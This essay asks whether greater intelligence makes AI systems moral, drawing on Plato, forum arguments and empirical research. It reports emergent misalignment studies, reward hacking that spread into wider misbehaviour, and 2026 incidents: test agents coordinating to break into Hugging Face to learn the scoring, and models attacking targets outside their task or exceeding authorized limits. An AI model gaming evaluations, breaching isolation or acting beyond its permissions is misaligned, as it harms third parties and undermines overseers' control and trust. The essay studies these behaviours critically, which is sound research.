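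Dung says a stronger argument would have to show that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it already has certain goals. For example, a child who didn't care what anybody thought or felt might never learn to talk properly. Engineers now train many systems by rewarding them for whatever results the engineers choose, and a program can become very good at collecting meaningless points. But Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce a mind able to handle the full range of difficult real-world tasks. The argument that some abilities require certain goals seems to be the best answer to Dung, because it doesn't depend on disputed views about moral truth and experiments could provide evidence about it.

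### From "good for the system" to "good"

In a forum post of May 2026 on the true, the beautiful and the good, Zsolt Tanko says he thinks these values would attract any sufficiently intelligent mind, wherever it started, because it would need them to function. His argument doesn't depend on moral realism.

His argument about truth is the strongest, since a mind with false beliefs will often fail to get what it wants. But a mind can want to know the truth without wanting others to know it. A card cheat, for example, needs to know which cards everyone holds and needs the other players not to know.

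As Tanko says, elegance is often a useful guide to good theories, although the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent years on a beautiful but false theory that fitted the planets' orbits around the five regular solids. A machine that valued elegance because it leads to truth would presumably ignore it in cases where it doesn't. The machine might also care about elegant theories and nothing else that people call beautiful. Diotima's lover soon wants to make the young better, but he begins with a beautiful person, and a machine that begins with elegant equations may never think about people.

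The argument about goodness goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence has to keep itself going.
2. So some things are good for it and others are bad for it, and it cares about the difference.
3. It therefore needs a concept of good, which comes to shape everything it thinks about.
4. So it values the good.

The word "good" changes meaning between step 2, where it is short for "good for this system", and the last line. A tapeworm also has to keep itself going, and a warm intestine is good for it, but we wouldn't say that a cleverer tapeworm would value the good. Xenophon's Socrates made a similar point when he told Aristippus that he knew of no good thing that wasn't good *for* something. Step 3 gives the concept a bigger role in the machine's thinking, but the concept is still about what is good for the machine.

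Step 1 is also doubtful. Bostrom points out that a machine might value its own survival only as a means to its goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would then call something good if it led to more paperclips, even if the machine wore out in the process.

Tanko denies that he is talking only about self-interest, and points out that as people have become able to meet their own needs, they have come to care more about animals and the environment. He expects a superintelligence, which could meet its needs even more easily, to do the same. But people in rich countries still eat more meat than people in poor ones. People also already had sympathy, which security and wealth allowed them to extend, so Tanko needs to explain why a mind without sympathy would begin to care about others once it was safe.

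When a reader asked Tanko whether he thought a superintelligence would discover true morality instead of committing genocide, he said he wasn't making such concrete claims. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that wipes us out.

### Can intelligence work without values?

Like Tanko, the Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen starts from the fact that living things maintain themselves, but he reaches a different conclusion about machines. In his August paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says that animals and plants have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and that evolution has given them internal signals that steer them away from danger before it kills them. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, because its ancestors' taste for sweeter ones kept them from being poisoned. In living things, values therefore develop together with the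 ability to act sensibly.

Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work without values like these, because it would face the *frame problem*, the difficulty of deciding which of countless possibilities are worth considering. A machine planning 20 steps ahead with 10 options at each step would have 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking them all at a billion plans a second would take more than 3,000 years. It therefore needs some way to judge which options matter. He concludes that a machine couldn't calculate the best way to maximize paperclips in the real world, and that the orthogonality thesis fails for any realistic intelligence.

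This is a good objection to the idea of a mind that reasons about everything and then adds a goal at the end. But the values that narrow a search needn't be moral. A wolf's instincts help it notice a limping deer and ignore the colour of the leaves, but they don't make it kind to the deer. A paperclip maker would likewise need a good sense of where to find steel. It also wouldn't need to find the best of the 10²⁰ plans to be dangerous, since a fairly good one might be enough.

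Heylighen thinks that today's language models have no drive to preserve themselves and take their goals from their users, so he doesn't rely on self-maintenance to make AI systems good. He thinks the models absorb human values from the text they learn from, which would mean that their values come from people rather than from their own intelligence.

### A proposal from the *Republic*

A philosopher writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026 worried that a machine might start with good values and then reason its way out of them. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is merely what benefits the stronger (338c). Later Glaucon tells of a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible, and asks why anyone who could get away with injustice should be just (359c–360d). A superintelligence might be in the shepherd's position, because it could be too powerful for anyone to punish. It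 would also have better evidence for Thrasymachus' claim than any human has, since it would know that people with their own interests had designed its values.

Socrates answers Glaucon that justice is part of the just person's own happiness. The philosopher proposes to make this true of machines by training an AI to count being moral as necessary for its own welfare. Its interests would then agree with its morals, and it would have a reason to keep its values when it examined them. The philosopher admits that other sets of values, including some hostile to humanity, might be just as stable, and concludes that we should choose the right set in advance.

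Another forum member objected that a superintelligence that was good at philosophy would try to find out what its welfare really consists in and revise the assessment, and nobody knows what it would conclude. The objection is strong if training changes only what the machine believes about its welfare. A child taught that sprouts are delicious will change her mind when she tastes one, but if we could make her actually like sprouts, tasting them would confirm what she thought. So the proposal requires people to shape what is actually good for the machine, and it is unclear how they would do that or check that they had.

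One commenter replied instead that a machine may not need a selfish reason to be good. The commenter imagined Thrasymachus asking Glaucon why he cares about kindness, and Glaucon shrugging and saying that he just does. Kant would prefer this answer, because someone who is honest only for his own welfare resembles the shopkeeper who charges fair prices to keep his customers. A clever machine that cared in this way would also find it harder to argue itself out of being good, since its concern for others wouldn't depend on a theory about its own happiness.

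The LessWrong proposal aims to keep a machine's values steady. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AIs whose values change as they consider moral arguments, and thinks people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to them. Bentham's Bulldog trusts moral reasoning about as much as anyone in the debate, but the essay's subtitle limits the handoff to AIs that are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Plato's philosophers also had to pass long tests of character before taking their turns at ruling.

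## What present AI systems show

People may be inclined to trust a cleverer machine even if they have never read an argument for doing so. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett studied this inclination in nine experiments with 3,895 participants, most of them British. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting any data.

### Why people expect clever machines to be good

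In the five main experiments, participants read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high, and others as very low. In other versions, the agent went from very low to superhuman intelligence after a breakthrough, which for Tom was a pill. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, the breakthrough raised the AI's morality score by about 1.1 points and Tom's by about 0.2.

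A moral agent might be one that knows what is right or one that wants to do it, so Myers and Everett went on to measure these separately. Their questions about *moral competence* asked whether the agent understood moral norms, could predict the good and bad results of its actions, and could justify them. Their questions about *moral motivation* asked whether it was concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. In one of these experiments, the breakthrough changed the ratings roughly as follows (the figures come from the paper's regression coefficients):

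| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The expectation in the first row is reasonable, since a more capable agent should be better at learning what people disapprove of. The second is harder to justify. Participants had just read that intelligence meant skill at reaching any goal, yet they expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about people. They expected this more of the AI than of Tom, although humans depend on other people and so have more reason to care about them.

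Danger ratings varied between experiments. In the last one, participants said directly how the breakthrough would change the agent, and they expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These answers are compatible, because we can trust a surgeon while knowing how much damage she could do.

OmegaAI's low starting point may explain some of the rise in motivation. A very stupid machine may have no motives at all, so any increase in intelligence would make concern for others at least possible. In two of the pilot experiments, the AI began at about the level of current models, and greater intelligence still raised its morality score. But those two experiments didn't measure motivation separately, so they don't fully rule out this explanation.

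Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this to developers' work in training models to behave well. If they are right, the public is roughly correct about today's products but wrong to think that greater intelligence itself makes them more moral. This mistake may do no harm for years, as long as developers keep training models to behave well.

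### Moral advice

Several studies have asked people to judge what a language model writes about right and wrong. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without being told which came from people and which from OpenAI's GPT-4. They generally preferred GPT-4's.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o did better than Appiah on almost every measure. The advantage was slight, but few people would do as well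 against such a distinguished ethicist.

Plato would have been suspicious of these ratings. In the *Gorgias* (459a–c), Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that an orator can be more convincing about health than a doctor, but only to people who know nothing about health. The 900 raters had no list of correct answers, so they could judge only how good the advice seemed. Style may also affect such judgments. In *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), raters found ChatGPT's answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of undergraduates, which the paper attributes to style. People's beliefs about who wrote an answer matter too. In the experiment described in *A moral Turing test*, participants often couldn't tell a model's justifications from a person's, and they agreed more with the ones they believed a person had written, whoever had written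 them.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found several biases and inconsistencies across different models. One was a tendency to answer "no", so a model's advice could depend on how someone worded the question. For example, a model with this bias could answer "no" both when asked whether to report a theft and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice can be superficially compelling without being sound.

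The models don't have moral knowledge by Socrates' standard, because their advice isn't stable enough. Most people would fail that standard too. By the ordinary standard, a model that can compete with a professional ethicist knows a good deal about what people consider right. But it's possible to write good advice for someone else without behaving well, so we need different experiments to find out how models behave.

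### Trained on flawed code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write flawed code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it might suggest violence to someone who asked for quick ways to make money, and it sometimes argued for getting rid of human beings.

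Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The harm seems to come from what the examples imply about the person supplying the code, not from the code alone.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 chosen in advance. Other training data can produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on 168 unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data.

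In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result with code and also got it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. One model trained on flawed code gave malicious answers 12.9% of the time. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the rate to 0.1%, and using correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%.

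This recovery bears directly on the claim that knowing the good is enough for doing it. The model could not have learned ethics from 120 pieces of secure code, so it had probably kept most of what it knew about right and wrong while it was giving malicious answers. Its conduct changed a great deal, twice, with little change in its moral knowledge. A Socratic could reply that this was never the kind of knowledge that governs conduct. If so, the studies of advice don't show whether a model has the kind that does, because they measure how well it answers moral questions.

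The experiments also give some support to Socrates' view that the virtues are one, since a single fault brought others with it and a little honest work in one subject improved behaviour in the rest. If good conduct is unified in this way, developers may not need to teach it one situation at a time. However, faults don't always occur together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often behaved badly in quite different ways.

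### Villains, or similar questions?

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters that a model learns about during its original training on large amounts of text. They looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after fine-tuning on bad examples. The most influential pattern normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the malice. On this account, a model fine-tuned on bad examples learns to play a villain because that is an easy way to get better at giving bad answers, and it then behaves like a villain in other situations too.

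In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Plato wanted to keep stories about wicked gods and heroes away from children, in case the children came to resemble those characters (*Republic* 377b–378e), and his worry seems to apply at least as well to language models.

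Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Using the model's representations from before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each test question was to the training examples. The more similar a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They argue that the bad behaviour spreads to whatever resembles the examples, without the model taking on a character. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

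Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on twelve openly available models and found a consistent effect in only two. The models had usually learned most of the coding task before their other behaviour deteriorated, so stopping the training early often prevented the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after a model was fine-tuned on harmless preferences about art, 5.9% of its coherent answers were classed as misaligned, compared with the 4.0% another team reported for flawed code. Some of the apparent malice in these tests may therefore be a side effect of any unusual training.

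Learning to cheat can also produce this effect. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but only some of them misbehaved more widely.

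### Two events of 2026

Researchers in these experiments set out to make models worse. In two cases in 2026, a company trying to make its models behave well had trouble with some of the world's most capable systems.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was probably to learn how the test's scoring worked.

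In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Neither case suggests hatred of anyone. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme may bear the examiner no ill will. He is clever in Aristotle's sense but lacks practical wisdom, and the agents' behaviour fits that description well. The test did require them to attack computer systems, so their fault was attacking the wrong ones.

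These two cases show that AI systems able to coordinate a complicated attack can still ignore limits that almost any human employee would recognize. Anyone who holds that enough intelligence guarantees good conduct therefore has to put the threshold above that level of ability. But two cases from one company are not enough to establish whether more capable systems behave worse on average.

### Do more capable models behave better?

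We can test the weaker claim, that intelligence tends to improve conduct, by comparing models of different ability. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more likely to go wrong after learning from flawed code. The correlation with size was 0.67, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, were consistently affected. Perhaps a better learner draws a wider lesson from the same bad examples, much as Plato thought that vigorous plants suffer most from bad soil. But other researchers, cited by Wang and colleagues, produced a rate of 40% in a model with only 14 billion parameters, so a model need not be large to be affected.

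A comparison of successive models by the AI Security Institute points to the same conclusion. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in simulations with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%.

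The later model's higher rate may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to misbehave, since completing an attack takes both. Suppose both models tried in 30% of runs. If the earlier one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the later one in nearly all, they would complete attacks in 6% and nearly 30% of runs, despite being equally inclined to misbehave. The later model would still be more dangerous because of its skill, like Plato's sharp-eyed rogue.

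The better agreement between capable models and human moral intuitions points the other way, but it has a different weakness. Developers usually improve a model's abilities and its training in values at the same time. These invented rates of misconduct show how misleading that can be:

| | Little training in values | Much training in values |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 10% | 4% |
| More capable model | 14% | 6% |

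In each column, the more capable model behaves worse. But a company that replaced the model at the top left with the one at the bottom right would see misconduct fall from 10% to 6%, and might wrongly conclude that greater intelligence had improved its model's character. Real figures could just as easily hide an improvement if a company cut back on training in values while making its models more capable. Outsiders rarely know how much of each kind of training a model has had, so published comparisons of successive models can't establish whether greater intelligence improves conduct.

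### What would count against the claim?

An optimist can say that the claim is about a different kind of mind from any of these systems. They do some tasks very well and others unreliably, and their advice can change with the wording of a question. A mind that really understood what is good might behave quite differently.

That is possible. But if present systems are too limited to count against the claim, they are also too limited to support it, so the optimist can't point to the quality of their moral advice. The optimist should also say in advance which results would be disappointing. Some experiments seem fair:

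- Train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same small amount of training in values, and give them chances to cheat. If intelligence tends to improve conduct, the larger ones should cheat less often, even when they are able to get away with it.
- Fine-tune a capable model on flawed code, and then let it reason for longer before it answers. If reasoning leads towards the good, the extra thought should make its answers less malicious. The early signs are mixed at best. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes adopted a "bad boy" character instead of correcting the fault.
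- Name a level of ability above which a system could not behave wickedly, and test the first system to reach it.

Bad results would be more informative than good ones, since a capable model might behave well in an experiment because it had recognized that it was being tested. Researchers would therefore need to examine how the model reached its decisions as well as what it did.

An optimist might dismiss all such experiments by arguing that only a mind far more intelligent than any we can now test would have to be good. Present evidence could not refute this claim, but we could find out whether it was true only by building such a mind.
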